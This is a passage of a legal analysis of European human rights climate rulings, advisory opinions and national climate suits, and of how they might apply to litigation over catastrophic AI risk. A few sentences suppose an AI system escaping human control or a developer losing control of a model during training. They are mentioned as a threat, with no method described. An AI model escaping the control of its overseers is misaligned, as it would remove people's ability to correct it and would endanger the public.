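They were particularly concerned about how many people could sue. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint in the public interest by someone whom the measure does not personally affect. Since climate change affects everyone to some degree, a generous test would have let almost anybody challenge national policy. To prevent this, the judges required an individual to prove two things:

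- The applicant is exposed to the harmful effects of climate change with high intensity, so that the government's action or inaction has significant consequences for that person.
- The applicant has a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

The judges called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. Three had submitted medical records and described their difficulties during heatwaves. The judges accepted that the heat had affected their quality of life, but found no critical condition that public measures or personal precautions could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

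The test for an association has three parts:

- It must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there.
- Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country.
- It must be genuinely qualified to represent people whose lives, health or well-being climate change specifically threatens.

The association does not have to show that any of these people would qualify as a victim. The judges reasoned that climate cases are complex and expensive, that the harm is collective, and that the people who will suffer most have little say in current decisions.

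The result looks odd, because an association can complain on behalf of people who cannot complain for themselves. Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, defends it in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) by comparing it with class actions in consumer, competition and data protection law, which also let a group challenge harm spread among many people. Tim Eicke, the British judge and the only dissenter, thought the majority had gone beyond any legitimate interpretation of the Convention.

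### What Switzerland had failed to do

The judges gave states little latitude over the goals of climate policy, because governments had already accepted the need to become carbon neutral. They left wide latitude over the means. In deciding whether a state has stayed within its margin of appreciation, the Court considers whether the authorities have paid proper attention to the need to:

1. set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions remaining until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
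2. set intermediate targets;
3. provide evidence that they are meeting the targets;
4. keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence; and
5. act in good time and consistently.

A failure on one point does not necessarily breach Article 8, but Switzerland failed on several. Its emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level, although the law required a 20% cut by 2020. Switzerland also had no statutory targets for 2025 to 2030 and had never calculated a carbon budget. The government replied that there was no established method for calculating one, but the judges doubted that any set of rules could work without a carbon budget or a similar figure.

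The judges also rejected the argument that one small country can do little about a global problem. A claimant need not prove that action by the state would have prevented the harm, only that the state neglected reasonable measures that had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

The ruling on Article 6 was narrower. Nobody can use that article to make a parliament pass a law, so most of the women's original request fell outside it, but it did cover their complaint about enforcing the existing 20% target. The Swiss courts had never examined the association's standing, and they had concluded, without looking properly at the science, that there was still time to act. The association therefore won under Article 6 as well. According to the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*, the Committee of Ministers, made up of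 representatives of the member states, supervises compliance. Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026) complained in October that Switzerland was still refusing to comply.

### The wrong applicant and the wrong states

Damien Carême is a former mayor of Grande-Synthe, a French coastal town at risk of flooding. France's highest administrative court had rejected his personal claim but accepted the town's, and in 2021 it ordered the government to do more to meet its 2030 emissions target. Carême took his own claim to Strasbourg. By then he had moved to Brussels as a member of the European Parliament and no longer had a home in the town, so the judges held in *Carême v. France* that he was not a victim. A resident could have avoided that problem, and the ruling did little harm to later claimants.

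*Duarte Agostinho* did much more damage. Six young people from Portugal sued their own country and 32 others over the effects of climate change, including wildfires and heatwaves. They went straight to Strasbourg, arguing that suing first in so many countries would be too great a burden. The judges held that the applicants should at least have tried the Portuguese courts, which were open to environmental claims.

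Later claimants can go to their national courts first, but they cannot avoid the ruling on the other 32 states. A state owes Convention rights to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means people on its territory. The main exceptions cover foreign territory that the state controls and people abroad in the power of its agents. The judges acknowledged that emissions in one country contribute to harm in another, but refused to create a new exception, which would have let people almost anywhere in the world bring claims against European states over emissions.

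The young Portuguese applicants gained little time over the Swiss women by skipping the national courts. They applied to Strasbourg two months earlier and received their judgment on the same day. The Swiss claimants had begun at home years before, so they reached Strasbourg with a specific law to criticise, a single respondent and a record of refusals by national courts. A group that did the same before taking an AI case to Strasbourg would avoid the weaknesses of both failed cases.

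### The tests in later cases

The Court gave five more climate rulings in 2025, and none of the applicants won. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* analyses these rulings.

| Case | Complaint | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Uricchio v. Italy and 31 Others* | Inadequate climate policy had contributed to breathing problems, skin rashes and anxiety | No jurisdiction over the other states; no medical certificates |
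| *De Conto v. Italy and 32 Others* | Storms and the prospect of further warming caused severe anxiety | No jurisdiction over the other states; three certificates did not link the applicant's condition to her complaint |
| *Engels v. Germany* | The German climate statute was still too weak after *Neubauer* | No specific vulnerability that available adaptation measures could not relieve |
| *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* | Norway issued oil exploration licences without fully assessing their effect on the climate | Individuals were not victims; the association had standing, but Norway could assess the effect before production |
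| *Fliegenschnee v. Austria* | Austria refused to ban the sale of fossil fuels | Individuals had not proved personal harm; Article 8 gave no right to that particular measure |

The judges repeatedly asked for medical evidence about individual applicants. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, for example, young people who said they suffered from climate anxiety had not supplied certificates confirming the diagnosis or its severity. The Court also kept considering what applicants could do to protect themselves. Critics fear that this shifts responsibility from governments to the people at risk.

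*Greenpeace Nordic* (October 2025) produced the most useful ruling for later claimants, although the applicants lost, as they had in Norway's Supreme Court. The European Court said that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that could harm Article 8 rights, it must assess the effects in good faith, in time, comprehensively and using the best available science. For an oil or gas project, the assessment must include emissions from burning the fuel, even if the state exports it. The authorities must also check that the project is compatible with their climate obligations and consult the public while every option is still open.

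Norway won because its law allowed for an assessment of an oil project's consequences before production began. The judges did not decide whether a state must limit oil production. Their ruling therefore requires a state to investigate the consequences of a dangerous project, but not necessarily to stop it.

In *Fliegenschnee*, three individuals and the environmental group Global 2000 had asked for a phased ban under Austria's Trade Act. The judges held that Article 8 does not entitle applicants to a measure of their choice from a particular authority, especially one that lacks the power to adopt it. They also thought the applicants had not properly supported their broader complaint about Austria's climate rules. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, a farmer's claim that drought threatened her property failed too, because the Court had never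 applied the right to property to climate change.

Global 2000's standing was also in doubt. The ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025) points out that the group had supplied neither its statutes nor details of its membership, but that it had applied in 2023, before the Court created the test that made these documents important. The Court never notified the Austrian government of the case, so the applicants had no round of written submissions in which to add the documents. The judges left the group's standing open. A claimant who files before the leading judgment on a subject therefore risks being held to a test that did not yet exist at the time of filing.

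The test for associations is not entirely predictable either. The Court accepted Greenpeace Nordic as a representative although it is not a membership organisation. Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, infers from *Fliegenschnee* that official recognition as an environmental organisation is not enough. She also criticises the judges for applying the climate test to a challenge against an administrative decision, since the Swiss case concerned gaps in legislation.

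Commentators disagree about how much *Fliegenschnee* changed. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) finds that the Court demanded no more than it had in earlier cases, while Pels (2026), in *Proving the Obvious*, thinks it also developed the earlier principles further.

### Müllner v. Austria: the case to watch

Mex Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis, may become the first individual to pass the climate test. He also has Uhthoff's syndrome, in which heat worsens the symptoms, and above 25°C he cannot move about independently and needs an electric wheelchair. His exposure is unusually intense and easy to document, while individual applicants in the earlier cases had difficulty showing such exposure.

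Austria raises a different defence, as Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) explains. Under the *Bosphorus* doctrine, named after a 2005 case, the Court presumes that a state respects the Convention when it carries out obligations under EU law, because the EU protects fundamental rights to an equivalent standard. Austria says that it complies with its EU climate targets, so the presumption should apply. Müllner replies that the targets are only minimums and that they allow more emissions than a fair share of the remaining global carbon budget would.

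Müllner applied in March 2021, and the Court notified the Austrian government in June 2024. The Court gave the case priority, and he made his last submission in March 2025. Jezebel's *Can You Sue Your Nation for the Effects of Climate Change?* reported in July 2026 that there was still no decision, and none appears to have followed as of early December 2026. Müllner has therefore waited more than five and a half years, despite his serious illness and the case's priority.

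### How a victory can contain an adverse precedent

*KlimaSeniorinnen* is the most important climate victory at Strasbourg, but the individual applicants who have failed since then lost under the test it created. A judgment usually decides several points, and each can become a precedent regardless of who wins the case. The Swiss association won on the state's duty, while the government won on the victim status of individuals. The judges also said that states have wide latitude in choosing how to fulfil that duty, which did not prevent the association from winning but later helped to defeat the applicants in *Fliegenschnee*.

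Judges who recognise a new duty have a reason to restrict who can enforce it, because they can then establish the principle without letting in thousands of cases. Pavli says in the Verfassungsblog article that such considerations can properly influence the rules on standing, provided that other routes to a remedy remain. A claimant who asks for a large new duty should therefore expect strict conditions with it. In this case the individual applicants could not challenge those conditions, because Grand Chamber judgments are final.

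Courts may find it easier to extend the part of *KlimaSeniorinnen* that hurts AI claimants than the part that helps them. The judges set a strict test for individual applicants because climate change affects everybody, and the same is true of catastrophic AI risk. They allowed associations to bring claims partly because of features specific to climate law, such as a treaty in which states had called climate change a common concern of humankind. A court could apply the strict test to AI and refuse the exception for associations. It could also decide that neither applies and return to its ordinary rules, which would create different problems for AI claimants.

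### A victim of a harm that has not occurred

Under the ordinary rules, someone who fears a future violation can complain only in "highly exceptional circumstances". The applicant needs reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation affecting them personally is likely, and suspicion or conjecture is not enough.

The closest cases to AI risk may be about nuclear power. People living near Swiss nuclear plants complained that they could not properly challenge the plants' operating licences in court. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997) and *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), the Court held that Article 6 did not apply, because the residents had not shown that they faced a serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger. In the second case it added that they were really objecting to nuclear energy in general, which was a matter for democratic decision. An AI claimant who objected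 to frontier development in general would risk the same answer.

A more helpful case is *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), about liquefied natural gas terminals in the Welsh port of Milford Haven. There had been no accident, but the Court accepted that the potential danger was closely enough connected with the applicants' private lives and homes for Article 8 to apply. They still lost, because the authorities had assessed the risks adequately. The case shows that applicants need not wait for an accident, but these applicants lived close to a particular hazardous site, and few people could describe their exposure to frontier AI that way.

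*KlimaSeniorinnen* slightly relaxed the requirement of imminence. The judges said that when future harm is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)", a lack of strict imminence alone should not keep the case out of court under Article 6. The median estimate of 5% in the survey of AI researchers is far below "highly probable".

If the judges used the climate test, the need for individual protection might be the easier of its two conditions to prove. People can protect themselves from a heatwave with shade and air conditioning, but nobody can take personal precautions against an AI system that has escaped human control. The other condition, intense exposure, would be much harder to prove, because if a catastrophe would kill everyone, no applicant is more exposed than the rest of the population.

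The best individual applicant would therefore be someone whom AI has already harmed or who faces a repeated danger. An example is a patient who missed urgent treatment because criminals had used AI to shut down a hospital's computers. The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* said that their strict test did not affect complaints about specific loss or damage that an individual had already suffered. Such a patient could ask the court whether the state had adequate rules against this kind of misuse. A favourable ruling could establish that the duty to regulate dangerous activities covers AI, even though the case would not be about extinction.

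### Could an association sue over AI?

Outside climate cases, an association cannot normally complain about threats to health or life, because only human beings can suffer them. The Court has occasionally made exceptions, as in *Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), where it allowed a charity to act for a disabled young man who had died in a psychiatric hospital and had no relatives to represent him. That exception would not help a group whose members are alive and able to sue for themselves.

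A group concerned about AI would have to persuade the Court to extend the climate exception. Several of the judges' reasons for that exception also apply to AI. Litigation would require technical evidence and money that few individuals have, the danger is collective, a catastrophe could be irreversible, and people too young to vote could suffer the consequences of decisions made now. Collective enforcement is also not new in this field, since EU law lets approved consumer bodies bring collective actions against companies over breaches of the AI Act.

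Other reasons apply less well to AI cases. In the climate case, the judges drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups access to courts, and on a survey showing that most member states already allowed such groups to sue. AI has no equivalent treaty. More fundamentally, the association had to represent people who faced specific threats or adverse effects, and it could point to deaths among older women in heatwaves. An AI group would have to say whose health or life was under threat and how.

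An association could improve its chances by preparing long before it sues. Its statutes should commit it to defending the human rights of people in the country concerned, and it should be able to document its membership, activities and governance. It should also bring the national case in its own name, as the Swiss association did. The national courts' failure to consider that association's standing later helped it at Strasbourg.

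Even so, the first such application would risk a ruling that the exception exists only for climate change, which would make it harder for associations concerned with any other widespread danger to sue.

### What an AI applicant could ask for

An AI claimant could not easily use the list of duties from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because governments have not agreed on a goal for AI safety. A state would probably keep wide discretion over both its goals and how it pursues them. A request for one specific measure, such as a ban on training more powerful models, would be especially unlikely to succeed after *Fliegenschnee*.

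The duty in *Greenpeace Nordic* looks more promising because the judges described it in terms of potentially dangerous activities in general, although the case was about oil. A claimant could argue that frontier AI is such an activity and that the state must assess its risks before allowing it.

The weakness of this argument is that most governments do not authorise AI models. Norway had to issue licences and approve plans, so the judges could tie the assessment to a government decision. An AI claimant might first have to establish that the state should create an approval procedure, relying on the older cases about licensing and supervising dangerous activities. The claim would be simpler if the government had itself decided, for example, to use a frontier model in an essential public service or to help pay for a developer's computing centre.

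Article 6 could help where the authorities are not enforcing an existing law on AI. In a country without such a law, the claimant would be asking for new legislation, which Article 6 does not cover.

### When the developers are in another country

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, which are not parties to the Convention, so nobody can bring a case against either country at Strasbourg. After *Duarte Agostinho*, someone living in Portugal would probably also fail in a claim against the United Kingdom over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, or against France over Mistral, because being harmed from another country would not bring them within that country's jurisdiction. In *Uricchio* and *De Conto*, the judges noted that the applicants had made no specific arguments about jurisdiction abroad. A later applicant could try to make some, but they would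 have to differ substantially from those that failed in *Duarte Agostinho* in 2024.

Residents can still sue their own state over a danger that begins abroad. The Swiss claimants complained partly about emissions from producing goods that Switzerland imported, and the government argued that it had no jurisdiction over those emissions. The judges answered that Switzerland clearly had jurisdiction over the claimants because they lived there, and that the extent of its responsibility for the emissions was a separate question.

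By the same reasoning, someone living in Germany could complain that Germany had let companies offer an American model there without adequate safeguards. The claimant would have to identify something Germany could do, such as restricting access to the model, protecting hospitals from attack or preparing for an engineered pandemic. These measures might well have a real prospect of reducing the harm from misuse. The claimant would find it much harder to argue that Germany could make a developer in California less likely to lose control of a system during training.

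A government sued over AI risk would argue that its contribution was too small to matter. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the judges rejected a similar argument because the climate treaties give each state its own share of responsibility. No treaty divides responsibility for AI risk in this way, but a claimant could still cite the general principle that a state is responsible for its own conduct, whatever others do.

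An EU member state could also argue that it was applying the AI Act and that the Court should therefore presume it was respecting the Convention. The ruling in *Müllner* may show how strong this defence is. It could be stronger than Austria's defence in that case, because EU climate law expressly lets member states set more ambitious targets, whereas the AI Act mostly sets uniform rules and limits what governments can add. If the Court accepts Austria's defence, an AI claimant in the EU will probably have to show that the Act itself gives clearly inadequate protection, or complain about something the Act leaves to national governments.

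## Choosing the court for an AI claim

Anyone who wants a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights has to choose a national court first, and a good enough result there would make the European case unnecessary. In most countries people can sue the government in an ordinary civil or administrative court. Some countries, including Germany and South Korea, also have a constitutional court that people can approach directly. Campaigners could instead persuade a government to seek an advisory opinion from an international court.

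The table compares these routes. The times come from climate cases, because there are no AI cases to go by.

| | National civil court | National constitutional court | Regional human rights court | Advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Varies; Dutch interest groups can sue for all residents | Usually individuals, over their own rights | Victims, and some associations in climate cases, after trying national courts | Mostly governments and UN bodies |
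| Time to a ruling | *Urgenda*: under two years to the first, six to the last | *Neubauer*: about one year; South Korea: about four | Swiss women: three and a half years, after three at home | 17 to 29 months, after years of diplomacy |
| Possible remedy | Order to achieve a result, declaration, sometimes damages | Parliament must repair or replace a statute | Finding of a breach; the state chooses how to comply | Statement of the law, with no order |
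| Influence over developers | Whatever that government has | Whatever that government has | Some through the UK and France; no claim against the US or China | Covers every state but binds none |
| Reach of a bad ruling | Small at trial, national after appeals | National, and very hard to undo | All 46 member states | Worldwide, as persuasive authority |

### Access to court and influence over developers

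The courts where a claim is easiest to bring are mostly in countries with little power over the leading developers. *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (Eckes, 2025) examined nineteen suits against European states over their general emissions policies and found that most judges were willing to decide them. Dutch and Belgian claimants could rely on the rights of the whole population. The German constitutional complaints in *Neubauer* came from 45 individuals, some of them in Bangladesh and Nepal. But no leading frontier developer is headquartered in any of these three countries, and the EU's AI Act limits what their governments can demand of foreign developers. The United States has far more power over the developers, but its federal courts are the least receptive.

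The United Kingdom is an intermediate case. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Parliament can regulate it without regard to the EU's AI Act. But under the Human Rights Act 1998, only someone who would count as a victim before the European Court of Human Rights can sue, and judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament or make ministers introduce one. In 2021 the High Court refused the campaign group Plan B Earth a full hearing of its human rights challenge to British climate policy as a whole.

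South Korea may be the most promising place for a constitutional claim. Earth.Org's *Climate Litigation* (2024) describes how nineteen young people sued over the country's climate targets and won in its Constitutional Court. The judges objected that the climate statute set no targets for 2031 to 2049. South Korea also has an AI statute, in force since January 2026, which places safety duties on developers of very large models and covers foreign companies whose services affect Korean users. A claimant could look for a similar gap in the AI statute. The government could then penalise a foreign company for its services in South Korea, though it would have little control over training in California.

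A constitutional claim is also the riskier of the two national routes. If the court ruled that the constitution does not protect people from this kind of danger, only a constitutional amendment or a later ruling by the same court could reverse that decision. A civil claimant who loses at trial can choose not to appeal, so that the higher courts do not rule on the question. Eckes argues that even unsuccessful cases can strengthen the idea that a subject belongs in court, and can show later litigants which routes are open. That is true when judges examine the government's conduct before rejecting the claim, but a claim dismissed without that examination brings only the second benefit.

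### How advisory opinions work

After a court receives a request for an advisory opinion, governments and international organisations submit written arguments, the court usually holds a hearing, and the judges publish their answer.

Courts differ on who may request an advisory opinion. At the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, the General Assembly and the Security Council can ask any legal question. Other UN bodies need authorisation and can ask only about matters within their own work. At the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, a single member state of the Organization of American States can ask. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights also accepts questions from African organisations that the African Union recognises. The Pan African Lawyers Union used that rule in 2025 to ask about climate change.

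Three courts have already given climate opinions:

| Court | Who asked | Request to opinion | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | A commission of small island states | December 2022 to May 2024 (17 months) | Greenhouse gases pollute the sea, so states must take all necessary measures to control them |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Chile and Colombia | January 2023 to May 2025 (almost 29 months) | States must show enhanced due diligence in protecting human rights from the climate emergency |
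| International Court of Justice | UN General Assembly | March 2023 to July 2025 (almost 28 months) | Treaties, customary law and human rights law all oblige states to protect the climate |

These times don't include the campaigning that came first. Palau and the Marshall Islands tried to take climate change to the ICJ in 2011 and failed, according to IDDRI, a French policy institute. In 2019 Vanuatu's government took up a proposal from a group of Pacific law students, and needed four more years to get the question through the General Assembly. The proceedings then grew so large that the Court extended its deadlines three times, according to the United Nations document containing the opinion. Ninety-six states spoke at the hearings. Many governments would probably want to take part in proceedings on AI too.

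The Inter-American Court took about as long, but the campaign beforehand could be much shorter because one willing government can make the request. The drawback for an AI claimant is that the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, the treaty the Court mainly interprets.

### What the climate opinions added to national cases

*Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026), by IGSD, an environmental institute in Washington, lists nine rulings that mention at least one of the opinions. It leaves out rulings in which judges ignored the opinions, so it cannot show how much difference the opinions make overall.

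The Inter-American opinion has the strongest legal effect in domestic law. Judges and officials in countries that have ratified the American Convention must apply the Convention as the Court interprets it, and IGSD treats the advisory opinion as part of that interpretation. A Colombian court cited the opinion in July 2025, less than three weeks after its publication, when it prohibited new mining licences in a high-altitude wetland. A Brazilian federal court relied on the opinion when it suspended the environmental licences of a coal mine and power station until the licensing process considered the climate.

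The ICJ's opinion has been useful mainly for interpreting laws that claimants could already invoke. Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) discusses three examples. In the Bonaire case, the Hague District Court quoted the ICJ's view that a state meets its obligations only if its policy is capable of achieving the goal. In June 2026, a Paris court cited the opinion when it held that a French statute on corporate vigilance covers climate change. Canada's Federal Court said the opinion was not binding but could influence how judges read domestic law and constitutional rights.

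The effect is likely to be weakest in the United States. ThePrint reported that American courts have always been ambivalent about the ICJ's opinions. The executive branch is openly hostile. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8 to welcome the climate opinion and call on states to comply with their obligations, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. The United States voted against, and its delegate referred to "so-called obligations".

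AI claimants could use parts of the climate opinion without waiting for an opinion on AI. The headnotes to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) list both the probability of harm and its severity as relevant to whether a state must act. That suits claims about AI, where the harm may be unlikely but would be immense. The Court also held that the duty to prevent harm applies even when many actors contribute to the harm, and that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. However, the duty covers significant harm to the environment, so a national judge would have to extend it to AI, as with the precautionary principle.

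### The nuclear weapons opinion

An advisory opinion can also help neither side, or help both. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In July 1996 the judges agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the law of armed conflict, but they split seven to seven on what followed from that, and the President's casting vote broke the tie.

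The first half of the resulting paragraph states that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. In the second half, the judges said that they "cannot conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They attributed this to the current state of international law and the facts available to them, according to *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a United Nations summary of the opinion. All fourteen judges wrote separately to explain their positions.

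Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) argues that the majority against legality was really ten to four. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. This is a reasonable way to count opinions, but governments with nuclear weapons could still rely on the exception the Court left open.

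The opinion did little for people who later tried to use it in court. In 1999 a Scottish judge acquitted three protesters who had damaged a barge connected with Britain's Trident nuclear submarines, partly because of the ICJ's reasoning. Scotland's highest criminal court ruled in 2001 that the judge had been wrong and that deploying Trident was not unlawful. The Marshall Islands later sued the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan at the ICJ to enforce the clearest part of the opinion, a unanimous finding that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament. The ICJ decided in 2016 that it had no jurisdiction.

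The ICJ might give an equivalent answer on AI. It might agree that states must take care to prevent private activities on their territory from causing serious harm abroad, but say that, given the current law and science, it could not determine whether this requires states to regulate frontier AI. Governments would cite that uncertainty in later cases, and few national judges would want to be more certain than the ICJ.

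The climate judges avoided such a split. Their advisory opinion was only the fifth unanimous one in the Court's history, according to the American Society of International Law. They had several climate treaties to apply and treated the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports as the best available science. Vanuatu's prime minister had told the General Assembly that "the science is settled", according to the United Nations meeting record, a claim nobody could make about catastrophic AI risk.

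### What a request about AI would need

The General Assembly is the safest body to request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. When the World Health Organization asked about nuclear weapons, the judges declined to answer because the legality of such weapons was outside the organization's work. The UN's telecommunications agency might face the same objection if it asked about AI and the right to life.

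A request does not need universal support. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear question by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, and the climate question without a vote. No state has a veto there, so the United States could not block a question about AI by itself. President Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). But the Assembly had already voted overwhelmingly for a 40-member scientific panel on AI despite strong American objections (The Pioneer, *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*). A majority for a legal question would probably be harder to assemble, because governments that want their own AI industries might not like the answer.

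The wording of the question would matter too. The nuclear question called for a yes or no answer, and the judges could not agree on either. The climate question asked what obligations states have, which allowed the judges to state the duties they agreed on and leave the rest undecided. A question about AI could ask what states must do to assess and reduce the risk that systems developed on their territory will cause serious loss of life elsewhere. A question about whether states must halt frontier development would be much more likely to divide the judges.

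Governments opposed to a request would ask the International Court of Justice not to answer it. The headnotes to the Court's 1996 opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, list the objections the judges considered, including that the question was vague and abstract and that an answer might affect negotiations. The Court will refuse only for compelling reasons, and it found none in the General Assembly's requests on nuclear weapons or climate change.

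The judges would also need evidence accepted by many governments. The UN panel could supply it, although the panel is new. Borenstein reports that a UN scientific brief warned in September of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Such a finding would help show that states know of the danger, but the judges would look for more agreement on its causes and remedies before describing any duty in detail.

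Even a good opinion would not bring quick results. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) observes in its assessment of the climate opinion that advisory opinions are not designed to be implemented quickly, and that their impact depends on the advocates, officials and courts who use them. The ICJ's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago increased the pressure on Britain to give up the islands, but Britain did not sign a treaty to hand them to Mauritius until 2025.

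### What senior judges have said about AI and human rights

Judges have spoken publicly much more about AI that makes decisions about people than about AI that could kill them. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned in 2019 that the growing use of algorithms in decision-making poses significant legal problems, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI* (2019).

In one of a series of speeches as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, Sir Geoffrey Vos considered how people could keep certain decisions in human hands, such as whether to take a child from its parents (Vos 2024, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*). He expected cost pressures to lead officials and judges to approve whatever a machine recommended. He doubted that the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights would prevent this.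 He also doubted that Article 8 would, even if judges read it as imaginatively as they had in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. He concluded that AI and climate change both call for a rethink of fundamental rights.

In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) returned to his suggestion that states consider amending the Convention to protect people in an age of very capable AI. He had become more confident about Article 6 and thought an AI system probably could not be an "independent and impartial tribunal", though he saw both sides of the argument. *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (New Law Journal, 2026) reported that he said in February 2026 that human judges must remain central to final decisions affecting people's lives.

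A government could quote these doubts to argue that protection from AI needs new rights, which only states can create. A claimant could reply that Vos was not discussing the right to life or the state's duty over dangerous activities, and that a lecture is not a precedent. His comments on climate cases may be harder to answer. He observed that claimants "struggle to identify what precisely they are entitled to require" from governments and companies, and an AI claimant who asked for a complete safety policy would have the same difficulty.

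### Why a narrow first claim costs less to lose

A court can reject a claim for a document or a risk assessment without deciding whether judges may review AI policy at all, or whether the right to life covers risks from AI. Losing on either of those points would harm later claimants most.

A court can strike out a claim for being too broad, as Canada's Federal Court did in September 2025. Two houses of the Wet'suwet'en, an Indigenous people in British Columbia, had challenged the country's greenhouse gas policies as a breach of their constitutional rights. The judge accepted that courts could decide such a case, but struck out the claim as "excessively broad" because it involved nearly 1,900 statutory provisions. He let the claimants amend it, but a less patient judge could have refused and ended the case more than five years after it began.

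Mario Peña Chacón asked for much less in Costa Rica. He challenged one decree because it did not require environmental impact assessments to cover climate change. The government replied that it first needed local data and land-use plans. In June 2026 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court rejected that argument and gave the authorities 18 months to write the missing rules, according to IGSD. That reasoning would help an AI claimant whose government says it knows too little about the risks to assess them.

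The Paris ruling was similarly limited. The judges gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to add the emissions from burning its products to its list of risks, but declined to tell it what to do about them.

Two English cases suggest that a narrow defeat may do little harm to later claims. In 2023 the Court of Appeal, whose panel included Vos, rejected a challenge by Friends of the Earth to $1.15 billion of British support for a gas project in Mozambique. The government needed only a "tenable view" that the project was consistent with the Paris Agreement, and it did not have to calculate the emissions from burning the gas before making its decision. The following year Sarah Finch, a campaigner from Surrey, won a case about a few oil wells in the UK Supreme Court. The judges held that planning law did require an assessment of the emissions from burning the oil. The earlier defeat did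 not block her claim because it concerned a different decision under different rules. The Paris judges later cited her victory.

Claims for disclosure are narrower still, and they have some support in human rights law. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 because the authorities had not given people living near a chemical factory essential information about its dangers. A claimant in an AI case would have to explain why *Guerra* should apply to people who do not live near a hazardous site, but would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

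Ordinary access-to-information laws avoid even that argument. In Britain, anyone can ask the government for the AI Security Institute's test results and appeal a refusal to a tribunal, whose first-level decisions do not bind later cases. In the EU, someone could ask the European Commission for the safety reports it receives from developers. The families in *Carvalho* failed because EU climate law did not single them out, but a person can challenge a Commission refusal addressed to them. The British government and the Commission would probably withhold a good deal for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality.

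A narrow victory may also change very little, because the government could publish the assessment and carry on as before. To get further, the claimant would have to find a serious fault in the assessment and sue again, which could take another year or two while developers released new models.

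## How lawsuits and legislation affect each other

A government that loses in court can ask parliament to change the law it lost under, and legislators sometimes change the law before any judgment. Anyone planning an AI suit therefore has to predict how a parliament will react as well as how a judge will rule. In climate litigation, legislators have abolished claims, and have strengthened the statutes claimants sued under and then weakened them again.

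### When a statute removes a claim

In 2004 eight American states, New York City and three land trusts sued four private power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The five defendants produced about a tenth of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. The claimants relied on public nuisance, the judge-made law against unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. They asked a federal court to cap the defendants' emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

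The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate carbon dioxide from power stations, and the Court held that federal judges therefore could not set limits of their own. The EPA had not yet set any limits, but the claim would have failed even if the agency had decided to set none, because Congress had given it that decision.

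Some of the same states had persuaded the Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, because they wanted the EPA to regulate cars. Four years later the power companies used that ruling to defeat the nuisance claim.

*Kivalina v. ExxonMobil* extended the rule to damages. Kivalina is an Inupiat village of about 400 people on a narrow strip of land in north-west Alaska. Sea ice used to shield it from autumn and winter storms, but the ice now forms later, and moving the village would cost between $95 million and $400 million. The village sued 24 energy companies for that cost. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that when a statute removes a right to sue, it removes every remedy that went with it. The villagers lost their claim even though the statute in question, the Clean Air Act, does not compensate people in their position.

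Displacement applies only to federal judge-made law. Federal law can also override state law, through pre-emption, but judges look for clearer evidence that Congress intended this. In 2011 the Supreme Court left open whether claimants could sue power companies under state nuisance law, and many cities and counties have since sued oil companies in state courts.

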